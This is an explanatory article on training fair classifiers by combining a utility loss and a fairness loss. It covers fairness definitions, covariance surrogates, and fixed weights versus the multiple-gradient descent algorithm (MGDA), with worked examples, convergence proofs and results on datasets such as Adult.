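# Combining the gradients of a task loss and a fairness loss: methods and convergence guarantees

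## Two losses and two gradients

Fair machine learning is the study of models that make good predictions and treat groups of people alike. Lenders, employers and hospitals use classifiers, models that sort cases into categories, when deciding who gets a loan, an interview or extra care. A classifier learns from past records and can approve one group far more often than another. Deleting the group label from the records does not fix this, because a model can often predict the label from the remaining features (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Many researchers therefore change the training to aim for both accuracy and fairness.

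Most of these models learn by gradient descent. A model has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss is a single number that falls as the model gets better at some job. The gradient of a loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training program moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again there, and repeats this many times. Training for two aims involves two losses and two gradients, which the program must combine into one update at each step. The usual rule adds the gradients with constant weights. The alternative, which came from mathematical optimization, computes new weights at every step.

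### The utility loss and two definitions of fairness

A lender has records of N past applicants. Applicant i has a label yᵢ, which is +1 for someone who repaid and −1 for someone who defaulted, and a group indicator aᵢ, which is 1 or 0. The model turns the applicant's features into a score sᵢ, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above zero.

The utility loss is the loss for this main task. Liu and Vicente (2020), in *Accuracy and Fairness Trade-offs in Machine Learning*, use the logistic loss, which is the average over all applicants of

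log(1 + exp(−yᵢ sᵢ)).

An applicant with a score of 2 who repaid adds 0.13 to the total before averaging, and one with the same score who defaulted adds 2.13. The logistic loss is a smooth replacement for a count of mistakes. It is also convex for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant called the intercept. Convex means that the graph of the loss is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. For a neural network, the same loss, called cross-entropy, is generally not convex in the parameters.

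Fairness has several competing definitions. Demographic parity requires that each group receive positive predictions at the same rate. If the lender approves half of group 0, it must approve half of group 1. Liu and Vicente call this freedom from disparate impact and measure violations by the gap between the two approval rates. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections. First, a lender could comply while approving creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on one group. Second, when the groups repay at different rates, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity.

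Hardt and colleagues propose equalized odds, which requires the true-positive and false-positive rates to be the same in each group. The true-positive rate is the share of eventual repayers whom the model approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of eventual defaulters whom it approves. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay in group 0 and 30 in group 1. A perfect predictor approves 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1. Its approval rates differ by 30 percentage points, which violates demographic parity, but it satisfies equalized odds because its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0% in both groups. An imperfect model with rates of 80% and 10% in both groups also satisfies equalized odds, and it approves 52 people in group 0 and 31 in group 1. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker version, equal opportunity, which compares only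 the true-positive rates.

The suitable fairness definition depends largely on how far one trusts the labels, because equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, argue that proportional outcomes are a suitable aim when the historical decisions behind the labels were biased against a group, but may be misleading when reliable ground truth exists.

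### A fairness loss that has a gradient

Neither definition can serve directly as a loss for gradient descent. If one applicant's score falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the lender still approves, so the approval rates and the gap between them stay the same. The gap changes only when someone's score crosses zero, and then it jumps. It is therefore a piecewise constant function of the parameters, with a gradient that is zero between jumps and undefined at them. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) points out that gradients vanish almost everywhere for any constraint on such rates, so a gradient-based method cannot use them. Zafar and colleagues had the same problem with the "80% rule", a US guideline under which one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80% of the other's.

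Training therefore needs a fairness loss, a differentiable stand-in for a fairness measure that is lower when the model treats groups more alike. Zafar and colleagues proposed the covariance between group membership and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary. Liu and Vicente use the score for that distance and square the result:

fairness loss = C², where C = (1/N) Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā) sᵢ.

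Here ā is the mean of the group indicator, which is simply the share of applicants in group 1. The formula is easier to read in another form. With N₁ applicants in group 1 and N₀ in group 0, the factor aᵢ − ā is N₀/N for a member of group 1 and −N₁/N for a member of group 0. Summing over everybody gives

C = (N₀N₁/N²) × (mean score in group 1 − mean score in group 0),

a result that Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, include among their theorems. For two groups of equal size the factor in front is 1/4. The fairness loss is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average score.

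Squaring penalizes a gap in favor of either group equally and avoids the kink an absolute value has at zero. The gradient of C² is 2C times the gradient of C. In a linear model, the gradient of C is a fixed vector proportional to the difference between the groups' average features, so the fairness gradient always lies along one line and shrinks to zero as C does. The squared covariance is also convex in a linear model, like the logistic loss. For equalized odds, one computes the covariance separately among repayers and defaulters.

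Equal average scores are a long way from equal approval rates, however. Take eight applicants, four in each group:

| | Scores, group 1 | Scores, group 0 | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 0 | C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Intercept raised by 2 | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 75% | 100% | 0 |
| Intercept raised by 4 | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

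The fairness loss is zero in every row, although the first model approves three times as many people in group 1 as in group 0 and the second favors group 0. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the covariance never depends on the intercept. Yet moving the intercept can change both approval rates and even reverse which group has the higher one.

The stand-in can also be nonzero when approval rates are equal. If two applicants in group 1 have scores of 2 and −1, and two in group 0 have scores of 1 and −2, the lender approves one person in each group. This is perfect demographic parity, but the mean scores differ by 1 and C is 0.25. A million copies of these four applicants would still give 0.25. Zafar and colleagues write that equal approval rates bring the covariance close to zero in a large enough sample, but this is true only if the mean scores are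 also equal.

How much damage this does depends on the model. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 points from Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They varied the strictness of the limit on covariance and the strength of regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. A stricter limit reduced the gap in rates of positive predictions for simple models but had no influence for complex ones. Their explanation is that a flexible model can shift the scores of a few individuals far enough to even out the averages while leaving almost everyone's decision unchanged.

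Closer stand-ins replace the step from rejection to approval with a steep curve. Examples are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the tanh-based loss of Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*. Khatti and colleagues give a guarantee for curves like the sigmoid. If the curve's value for every applicant lies within γ of 0 or 1, and the groups' mean values differ by at most ε, then the true approval rates differ by at most ε + γ. In tests on Adult and a dataset of law students, they set targets for the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Models trained with a plain sigmoid fell well short of the targets. When they multiplied the scores by 50 before applying the sigmoid, which makes the curve much steeper, the results closely matched the targets.

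A steeper curve is flatter away from the threshold, so it brings back some of the original problem. Padh and colleagues warn that a better approximation can make the gradient behave worse. Khatti and colleagues report no such trouble, though they used a solver that treats fairness as a hard constraint instead of a second loss. The choice of surrogate doesn't change how the gradients are combined, but it does determine how reliably a low fairness loss at the end of training indicates a fair model.

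### Fixed weights and changing weights

Write f_u for the utility loss and f_f for the fairness loss, and g_u and g_f for their gradients. A fixed-weight sum, also called scalarization, is a single loss w_u f_u + w_f f_f with constant weights. Differentiation is linear, so its gradient is

w_u g_u + w_f g_f,

the same weighted sum of the two gradients. A programmer who computes the gradients separately, multiplies them by 0.7 and 0.3 and adds them takes exactly the steps of one who trains on 0.7 f_u + 0.3 f_f from the start. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, make the equivalence explicit for a model with three objectives, where the update with fixed weights is ordinary gradient descent on the summed loss. Computing separate gradients therefore gains nothing by itself.

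Gradient-level methods replace fixed weights with dynamic weighting, in which the program recomputes the weights at each step from the gradients or the losses. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides the rules into loss balancing and gradient balancing. A loss-balancing rule might compare how much each loss fell over the last two iterations and give more weight to the one that fell less. A gradient-balancing rule uses the lengths of the gradients and the angle between them. Each step may still follow a weighted sum of the gradients, but the steps together need not descend any one fixed loss, so the standard convergence proof for gradient descent does not directly apply.

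A model with two parameters is enough to see why anyone would want changing weights. Suppose that at the current parameters

g_u = (4, 0) and g_f = (−1, 1).

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Here it is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, and the angle between the two gradients is 135 degrees. Two gradients conflict, by definition, when their inner product is negative. A small descent step on either loss alone then raises the other.

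Suppose the program adds the gradients with equal weights of 1, which gives (3, 1), and takes a step of size η against that sum. For small η, each loss changes, to first order, by −η times the inner product of its own gradient with (3, 1). The utility loss changes by −η(4 × 3 + 0 × 1) = −12η, and the fairness loss changes by −η(−1 × 3 + 1 × 1) = +2η. The model becomes less fair even though the summed loss falls by 10η, as expected from gradient descent.

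Suppose the utility gradient is (4, 0) and the fairness gradient is (−1, 1). Weighting them by w and 1 − w gives the update vector (5w − 1, 1 − w). To first order, a step against this vector lowers the utility loss if w is above 1/5 and the fairness loss if w is below 1/3. With w = 1/4, the vector is (0.25, 0.75), and a step with learning rate η lowers the utility loss by η and the fairness loss by 0.5η. An update direction that lowers both losses to first order is called a common descent direction.

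Fixing w at 1/4 throughout training would not work, because the gradients change as the model's parameters change. If the utility gradient later shrinks to (1, 0) while the fairness gradient stays the same, only weights between 1/2 and 2/3 lower both losses, and a step with w = 1/4 raises the utility loss by 0.5η.

Whether such a rise matters is debatable. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) use the same sign test to define conflict in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, but say that conflict is not harmful on its own, because averaging the gradients is the correct way to descend the average loss. They expect trouble when the conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and because the slopes change quickly along the step, the first-order estimate overstates the gain on the dominant loss and understates the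 harm to the other. In the example, the utility gradient has length 4 and the fairness gradient about 1.4, so utility dominates the plain sum.

The gradients' lengths also depend on the units of the losses. If the programmer multiplies the fairness loss by 10, its gradient becomes (−10, 10), the plain sum becomes (−6, 10), and the same step now raises the utility loss by 24η, even though the applicants and the model are unchanged. The scores in a covariance have no natural scale, so a fixed weight means little until someone tunes it to the data.

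### Pareto-optimal and Pareto-stationary models

With two losses there is usually no single best model. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both losses and better on one. Suppose model A has a utility loss of 0.30 and a fairness loss of 0.10, model B has 0.35 and 0.04, and model C has 0.36 and 0.10. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that Pareto-optimal models reach. A model is weakly Pareto optimal if no other model is strictly better on both losses, so it may still be possible to improve one loss without worsening the other.

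The shape of the Pareto front limits which models fixed weights can find. Suppose the only attainable loss pairs are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), all of which are Pareto optimal. With weights w and 1 − w, their weighted sums are 1 − w, w and 0.6. One of the first two sums is always at most 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the third pair. Chen and colleagues note that minimizing a fixed-weight sum reaches only the convex parts of a front, and finds only the endpoints if the front is concave throughout.

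Checking Pareto optimality would require comparing a model with every other possible model, which is infeasible for a neural network, so theorists use a local condition instead. A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the two gradients, with non-negative weights summing to one, is zero. With two losses, this happens if either gradient is zero or if the two point in exactly opposite directions. For example, the gradients (4, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel with weights of 1/5 and 4/5. No common descent direction exists at such a point, because the same weighted average of the two losses' first-order changes is zero for every possible step, so the changes cannot both be negative.

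The stationarity measure R turns this yes-or-no condition into a quantity:

R = the smallest value of ‖w g_u + (1 − w) g_f‖² for w between 0 and 1,

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. It is the squared length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, defines it this way for any number of losses, and it is zero exactly at Pareto-stationary points. Away from them, a step against that shortest vector lowers both losses, which is the idea behind the multiple-gradient descent algorithm. In the running example R is positive, because the second entry of (5w − 1, 1 − w) vanishes only at w = 1, where the first entry is 4.

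*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) uses the length without squaring it. This matters when comparing theorems, because a bound on R that shrinks like 1/T after T steps is equivalent to a bound on the length that shrinks like 1/√T. With a single loss, the length is the size of the gradient, which is the standard measure of convergence for gradient descent on nonconvex functions.

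Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary, but the reverse holds only under certain conditions. Hu and colleagues restate the classical result that a Pareto-stationary model is weakly Pareto optimal if both losses are convex, and Pareto optimal if both are strictly convex. The losses of neural networks are generally not convex, so a Pareto-stationary point could even be a local maximum of one of the losses, since the gradient is zero there too.

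Even when both losses are convex, a Pareto stationary model may not be Pareto optimal. For example, a linear model might ignore every feature and give all applicants the same positive score, so that the lender approves everybody. The mean scores are then equal, so C and the fairness gradient 2C∇C are both zero. Putting all the weight on that gradient gives R = 0, so the model is Pareto stationary whatever its utility loss. It is also weakly Pareto optimal, because no model can have a squared covariance below zero. But unless the shared score is the best constant, changing the intercept would lower the utility loss and leave the fairness loss at zero, an improvement that a rule stopping at R = 0 would miss.

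## 2000 to 2018: a direction that lowers both losses

Mathematicians worked out a rule for combining conflicting gradients long before anyone used it for fairness. Chen traces it to a 1980 paper by Mukai. In *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization*, Fliege and Svaiter (2000) proposed a method that doesn't require weighting or ranking the losses. They proved that it converges to a point that meets first-order necessary conditions for Pareto optimality. With a single loss, it reduces to ordinary steepest descent.

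The method's usual name comes from engineering design. *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, a 2009 report by Désidéri of the French research institute INRIA, is about designs evaluated by criteria from several disciplines. The report uses MGDA for a cooperative phase, in which every criterion improves. It also describes an optional competitive phase, set up as a game, in which some criteria improve while others worsen. Désidéri (2012) proved in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* that MGDA converges to a Pareto-stationary point.

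### The min-max problem and its dual

Suppose the program moves the parameters a small distance along a vector d, and write a · b for the inner product of two vectors. To first order, the utility loss changes at the rate g_u · d and the fairness loss at the rate g_f · d. The larger of these numbers belongs to the loss that does worse. MGDA chooses d to make the worse rate as low as possible:

d = the vector that minimizes max(g_u · d, g_f · d) + ½‖d‖².

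Without the second term there would be no minimum, since doubling d would double the first-order decrease in each loss. With only one gradient g, the minimizer is −g, the usual descent step.

This problem has as many unknowns as the model has parameters, but it has an equivalent form, its dual, with a single unknown. The larger of two numbers is also the largest of all their weighted averages. The maximum above is therefore the largest value of v · d, where

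v = w g_u + (1 − w) g_f

and w ranges from 0 to 1. The task is now to minimize v · d + ½‖d‖² over d after maximizing it over w. The expression is convex in d and linear in w, so a standard minimax theorem allows the two operations to change places. For a fixed w, the best d is −v, and the expression then equals −½‖v‖². Maximizing this over w means making v as short as possible.

The solution is therefore d = −v, where v is the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. The stationarity measure R is the squared length of v. *Complexity of gradient descent for multiobjective optimization* (Fliege, Vaz and Vicente, 2018) derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers. The derivation replaces the maximum with an upper limit on both rates, and the multipliers on the two constraints are the weights. The calculation determines w, so the user does not have to supply it.

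### The weight for two gradients

*Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs* (Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri, 2014) gives a simple picture of the dual, in which the two gradients are arrows from the origin. Their weighted averages fill the line segment between the two tips, and v is the point on that segment nearest the origin.

To find it, write v = g_f + w(g_u − g_f) and expand the squared length:

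‖v‖² = ‖g_f‖² + 2w g_f · (g_u − g_f) + w²‖g_u − g_f‖².

This is a parabola in w. Setting its derivative to zero gives

w = g_f · (g_f − g_u) / ‖g_u − g_f‖².

If the result is below 0, the program uses 0, and if it is above 1, it uses 1. If the two gradients are identical, the denominator is zero, but then every weight gives the same v. The formula needs only three inner products, so it takes little computation even for a model with millions of parameters.

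In the running example, g_u = (4, 0) and g_f = (−1, 1). The difference g_f − g_u is (−5, 1), its inner product with g_f is 6, and its squared length is 26. The utility weight is therefore 6/26 = 3/13, and

v = (3/13)(4, 0) + (10/13)(−1, 1) = (2/13, 10/13).

The inner product of v with g_u is 8/13, and so is its inner product with g_f. A small step of size η against v lowers both losses by 8η/13, or about 0.62η. R is also 8/13. The other two rules from the same starting point compare as follows:

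| Rule | Update vector | Change in utility loss | Change in fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 1) | −12η | +2η |
| Fixed w = 1/4 | (0.25, 0.75) | −η | −0.5η |
| MGDA, w = 3/13 | (0.15, 0.77) | −0.62η | −0.62η |

Fiorini and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal whenever the point nearest the origin on the line through the two gradients' tips lies within the segment between them. At that point, v is perpendicular to g_u − g_f, so its inner products with g_u and g_f are equal. This is always the case when the gradients conflict, because a negative inner product makes the formula give a value strictly between 0 and 1.

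When the gradients point in similar directions, the formula can give a value of w outside that range. With g_u = (4, 0) and g_f = (1, 1), it gives −0.2, so the program sets w to 0 and steps against the fairness gradient alone. The fairness loss then falls at rate 2 and the utility loss at rate 4.

MGDA tends to give the longer gradient less weight. In the running example, the utility gradient is almost three times as long as the fairness gradient and gets less than a quarter of the weight. This stops a large gradient from dominating the update, but the update still depends on the units of the losses. If the programmer multiplies the fairness loss by 10, its gradient becomes (−10, 10) and the utility gradient's weight w rises to 30/37. Both losses still fall, each at a rate of 5.4, whereas the plain sum raised the utility loss after the same change. In the original units, however, the fairness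 loss falls at a rate of only 0.54, a tenth of the rate for utility. A later version of the algorithm divided each gradient by a scaling factor first, and Fiorini and colleagues describe the choice of those factors as very important but arbitrary.

### Why both losses fall

The proof of common descent uses only the fact that v is the nearest point of the segment to the origin. Let g be either gradient, and move a fraction t of the way from v towards g. The new point, v + t(g − v), is still on the segment, so it cannot be closer to the origin than v is:

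‖v‖² + 2t v · (g − v) + t²‖g − v‖² ≥ ‖v‖².

Subtract ‖v‖² from both sides, divide by t and let t shrink to zero. What remains is v · (g − v) ≥ 0, or

g · v ≥ ‖v‖² = R.

A step of size η against v changes the loss by −η g · v to first order, so each loss falls at a rate of at least R. If R is positive, v is a common descent direction. If R is zero, the model is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary, because if R were positive, a small enough step would lower both losses.

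### How quickly R must shrink

A first-order rate holds only for very small steps. To bound the effect of an actual step, suppose that each loss f has a lower bound and is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. In a linear model, both the logistic loss and the squared covariance meet these conditions. For any move s, smoothness implies

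f(x + s) ≤ f(x) + ∇f(x) · s + (L/2)‖s‖².

MGDA with step size 1/L makes the move s = −v/L. By the inequality from the last proof, the middle term is at most −R/L. The last term is R/(2L). Writing R_t for the value of R at step t,

f(x_{t+1}) ≤ f(x_t) − R_t/(2L).

Now add up these inequalities over T steps, from x₀ to x_T. Every intermediate loss value appears once on each side and cancels, which mathematicians call telescoping. This leaves

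R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{T−1} ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − f(x_T)) ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − inf f),

where inf f is the greatest lower bound of the loss. The smallest of T numbers is at most their average, so

smallest R in T steps ≤ 2L(f(x₀) − inf f)/T.

The bound holds whether f is the utility loss or the fairness loss, so the smaller bound applies. Suppose L is 2, the utility loss starts at 0.60, the fairness loss starts at 0.05, and neither can go below zero. The utility loss gives a bound of 2.4/T and the fairness loss gives 0.2/T, so at least one of the first 200 models must have an R of 0.001 or less.

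Fliege and colleagues proved this kind of bound for an algorithm that doesn't require knowing L. It tries a step size of 1 and halves it until every loss has fallen far enough, which changes the constants in the bound but not the rate. The algorithm needs at most on the order of 1/ε² steps to bring the length of v below ε, the same order as gradient descent on a single nonconvex loss. They note that Grapiglia had already proved a bound of this order for a different family of methods in a 2014 thesis. A single constant L is often too strong an assumption for neural networks, and *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024) extends the theory to a weaker condition.

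The telescoping works because each loss falls at every step. Other rules for changing the weights may lower only the current weighted sum, which does not guarantee progress when the weights can change freely. Suppose a program uses weights of 0.9 for utility and 0.1 for fairness, and its step lowers the utility loss by 1 and raises the fairness loss by 1. The weighted sum falls by 0.8. The program then swaps the weights, and its next step raises the utility loss by 1 and lowers the fairness loss by 1. The new weighted sum also falls by 0.8, but both losses are back where they started.

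### MGDA in deep networks

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) extends MGDA to deep networks that learn several tasks at once. These networks have a shared part, which turns an input into an internal representation, and a separate output part for each task. The tasks' gradients conflict only on the shared parameters, so the method applies MGDA to those and trains each output part by ordinary gradient descent on its own loss.

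The existing algorithms for finding the shortest weighted average suited large numbers of points in two or three dimensions, whereas a network has a few gradients in millions of dimensions. Sener and Koltun therefore used the Frank-Wolfe method, which starts from equal weights and repeatedly shifts weight towards the gradient that has the smallest inner product with the current average. The two-gradient formula determines the size of each shift. With only two losses, the formula gives the answer directly, without iteration.

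The second obstacle was that each task needs its own backward pass through the network to compute its gradient. Sener and Koltun instead compute the weights from the gradients with respect to the shared representation, which a single backward pass provides for all tasks. On a problem with 40 tasks, this cut the training time from 430 hours to 16. They state a theorem that, if the matrix of derivatives linking the representation to the shared parameters has full rank, the resulting update is either zero, at a Pareto-stationary point, or lowers every loss.

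The second half of that theorem is too strong, as a small example shows. Suppose the parameters are θ₁ and θ₂, the representation is z₁ = θ₁ and z₂ = θ₂ − θ₁, and the two losses locally equal 4z₁ + z₂ and −4z₁ + z₂. The matrix of derivatives of z with respect to θ has full rank. The gradients with respect to the representation are (4, 1) and (−4, 1), and their shortest weighted average, (0, 1), uses equal weights. But the gradients with respect to the parameters are (3, 1) and (−5, 1), and their average with equal weights is (−1, 1). A step of size η against that vector raises the first loss by 2η. Exact MGDA would use weights of 5/8 and 3/8 and lower both losses. With one utility loss and one fairness loss, the exact method needs only two backward passes, so there is little reason to give up its guarantee.

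The shortcut nevertheless did well in Sener and Koltun's experiments on three datasets. MultiMNIST consists of overlapping pairs of handwritten digits, and the network must name both. CelebA has 200,000 photographs of faces, each labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Cityscapes is a collection of street scenes, and the network labels every pixel and performs two related tasks.

| Test | Separate models | Equal fixed weights | MGDA with shortcut |
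|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMNIST, left-digit accuracy | 97.23% | 96.46% | 97.26% |
| MultiMNIST, right-digit accuracy | 95.90% | 94.99% | 95.90% |
| CelebA, average error | 8.77% | 9.62% | 8.25% |
| Cityscapes, pixel-label overlap score | 60.68% | 54.59% | 66.63% |

On MultiMNIST they also searched over other fixed weights and found none that matched MGDA. They did not do this on CelebA because searching over combinations of 40 weights is infeasible. The tables give one figure per method with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. They trained the networks on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, and the proof above does not hold for this kind of training.

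### What the guarantee omits

The bound on R doesn't determine which point on the Pareto front MGDA reaches. Suppose the two losses are half the squared distances from the parameters to (1, 0) and to (−1, 0). The Pareto-optimal points are those on the segment between the two targets. From (0.8, 1), the gradients are (−0.2, 1) and (1.8, 1), and their shortest weighted average is (0, 1). Here L is 1, so a single step takes MGDA to (0.8, 0), where the losses are 0.02 and 1.62. From (−0.8, 1) it goes to (−0.8, 0), where the two values are swapped, so the starting point alone determines which loss ends up low. Training on an equal-weight sum would reach (0, 0), with losses of 0.5 each, from either start. Later methods let the user guide MGDA with a reference vector, a chosen ratio between the two losses.

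Fliege and colleagues' results for convex losses lead to a similar conclusion. If the parameters and the weights both converge, MGDA ends at a minimum of a fixed-weight sum of the losses. The weights in that sum are the ones MGDA converges to, so they aren't known before training.

If both losses are convex, a Pareto stationary model is also weakly Pareto optimal. Stationarity means that w g_u + (1 − w) g_f is zero for some w between 0 and 1. The weighted sum w f_u + (1 − w) f_f is then a convex function with zero gradient at the model, so the model minimizes it. A model that was strictly better on both losses would have a lower weighted sum, so no such model exists. If both weights are positive, the stationary model is fully Pareto optimal, because improving one loss without worsening the other would also lower the sum. If one weight is zero, the model may be only weakly Pareto optimal.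 As *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond* explains, every minimizer of one loss is weakly Pareto optimal, however bad it is on the other.

The argument does not apply to the nonconvex losses of deep networks. Sener and Koltun write in their abstract that their method yields a Pareto-optimal solution, but their theorem concerns only Pareto-stationary points.

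Fixed weights also lead to such a point, so reaching one isn't an advantage of MGDA either. Gradient descent on w f_u + (1 − w) f_f drives the gradient of that sum towards zero. This gradient is a weighted average of g_u and g_f, so its squared length is at least R. The standard proof for a single loss, applied to the weighted sum, therefore gives the same bound as before. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update*, prove a rate for a hybrid that uses MGDA when the gradients differ by more than a threshold and fixed weights otherwise. The rate doesn't depend on the threshold. MGDA's advantage is that neither loss rises along the way, which fixed weights don't ensure.

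### A trap at zero feature weights

Requiring that neither loss rise can be a serious drawback when one of them is a fairness loss. If the fairness loss is the squared covariance, a model that gives every applicant the same score is Pareto stationary, however badly it predicts. Logistic regression programs often start in this state, with every weight at zero.

The following calculation does not come from the papers discussed above. Take four applicants, with one repayer and one defaulter in each group. Feature x₁ is 1 in group 1 and −1 in group 0. Feature x₂ is 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. The score is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + b, where b is the intercept, and all three parameters start at zero. The utility loss is log 2, or 0.693. Since C equals θ₁/2, the fairness loss is θ₁²/4, and

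g_u = (0, −0.5, 0) and g_f = (0, 0, 0).

The formula gives w = 0, so v is zero and the parameters do not change. Every later step repeats the same calculation, so full-gradient MGDA never changes them.

Raising θ₂ to 2 gives both repayers a score of 2 and both defaulters a score of −2. The lender then approves both repayers and neither defaulter, which satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. The utility loss drops to 0.127, and the fairness loss stays at zero. Gradient descent on the plain sum of the losses raises θ₂ on its first step, because the initial gradient is (0, −0.5, 0).

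Starting slightly away from zero barely helps. If θ₁ starts at 0.002, C is 0.001 and the fairness loss is 0.000001. For these four applicants L is 1/2, so the step size 1/L is 2. The first MGDA step returns θ₁ almost exactly to zero and raises θ₂ by only about 0.000002. Because the weight w is strictly between 0 and 1, both losses fall at the same first-order rate. The fairness loss can fall by at most 0.000001, so the utility loss can fall only by a similarly small amount before MGDA stalls.

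The same problem arises with any differentiable fairness loss, not only the covariance. The gradient is zero at the loss's minimum, so every model that is perfectly fair by that measure is Pareto stationary, including models that make the same prediction for everyone because they have learned nothing. Multi-task learning rarely starts at such a point, since an untrained network does not usually minimize any of its task losses. Training for accuracy first doesn't solve the problem, because g_u is zero at a minimum of the utility loss and MGDA would again leave the model unchanged and just as unfair.

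## 2020 to 2021: the first uses for fairness

Plain MGDA stalls when the fairness loss is close to zero, and it returns a single model whose trade-off depends on the starting point. The first researchers to apply it to fairness worked around both weaknesses. Liu and Vicente trained many models from random starting points and let the user choose among them. Padh and colleagues trained a neural network and mixed some of the utility loss into the fairness loss. Both teams used SMG, the mini-batch version of MGDA, although the noise in mini-batch gradients weakens the guarantee of common descent.

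### One loss for each group

The simplest design has no fairness loss. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (Liu and Vicente, 2021) splits the records into two groups and gives each group its own logistic loss, aiming for equal accuracy in both. A model that has learned nothing does not minimize either group's loss, so it is no longer automatically Pareto stationary.

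They tried this on four small public datasets and split each one on a yes-or-no feature, which they identify only by its number. On a dataset called svmguide3, ordinary training on all 1,243 records classified 79.4% of the larger group correctly but only 23.0% of the smaller group, which has 61 members. Their method produced more than 1,500 models, and they report the training accuracy of five:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
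|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 80.6% | 75.5% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 32.9% |
| Smaller group | 29.5% | 41.0% | 55.7% | 72.1% | 85.2% |

None of the five models does well on both groups. The third comes closest to equal accuracy, and its accuracy on the larger group is about 15 points lower than with ordinary training. MGDA lowers both groups' losses where it can, but this design has no fairness loss to minimize the gap between their accuracies, so the user has to pick a model in which they happen to be close.

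### A list of models instead of one

The method behind those 1,500 models is PF-SMG, short for Pareto-front stochastic multi-gradient. It keeps a list of models and repeats three steps:

1. Add slightly perturbed copies of models on the list.
2. From each model, make several short SMG runs and add the model at the end of each run. The runs draw different mini-batches, so they end in different places.
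3. Delete every model that another model on the list dominates.

Suppose the list holds two models, with utility and fairness losses of (0.30, 0.10) and (0.35, 0.04). Short runs from the first reach (0.29, 0.09) and (0.31, 0.07), and short runs from the second reach (0.34, 0.05) and (0.36, 0.05). The new model at (0.29, 0.09) dominates the original at (0.30, 0.10), and the original at (0.35, 0.04) dominates the new model at (0.36, 0.05). Deleting the two dominated models leaves four, with losses ranging from (0.29, 0.09) to (0.35, 0.04). Over many rounds, the list moves towards the Pareto front and spreads along it.

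In the fairness experiments, the list started with five random models. The loop stopped when the list had more than 1,500 models or a chain had more than 1,000 SMG steps. The random starts keep the search away from the all-zero model, at which MGDA never moves. There is no proof that the list eventually covers the front. Liu and Vicente know of convergence results for single points, but not for a whole front under reasonable assumptions.

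In their main experiments, Liu and Vicente paired the logistic loss with the squared covariance in a linear model. Both losses are convex, so training once for each of many fixed weights could in principle reach the entire Pareto front. In practice, however, they point out that evenly spaced weights often produce models that are spread unevenly along the front. On a convex problem, PF-SMG can therefore cover the front better or with less computation, but it can't find trade-offs that fixed weights would miss.

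### The price of parity on Adult

The first test used the Adult dataset, on which *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) later tested PF-SMG again. After cleaning, the dataset has records for 45,222 people. About 31.3% of the men and 11.4% of the women earn more than $50,000, so a perfect predictor would violate demographic parity by about 20 percentage points. Gender was not an input to the model. Liu and Vicente trained the model on 60% of the records, used 10% to tune the method and measured the results on the remaining 30%.

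The most accurate models gave women the fewest high-income predictions. Bringing the gap between men's and women's rates of high-income predictions close to zero reduced accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. The unconstrained network that Padh and colleagues trained on Adult was right 83% of the time, while predicting a low income for everyone is right 75% of the time. The loss of 1.5 points is small, but it is about a fifth of what the network gained over that constant prediction.

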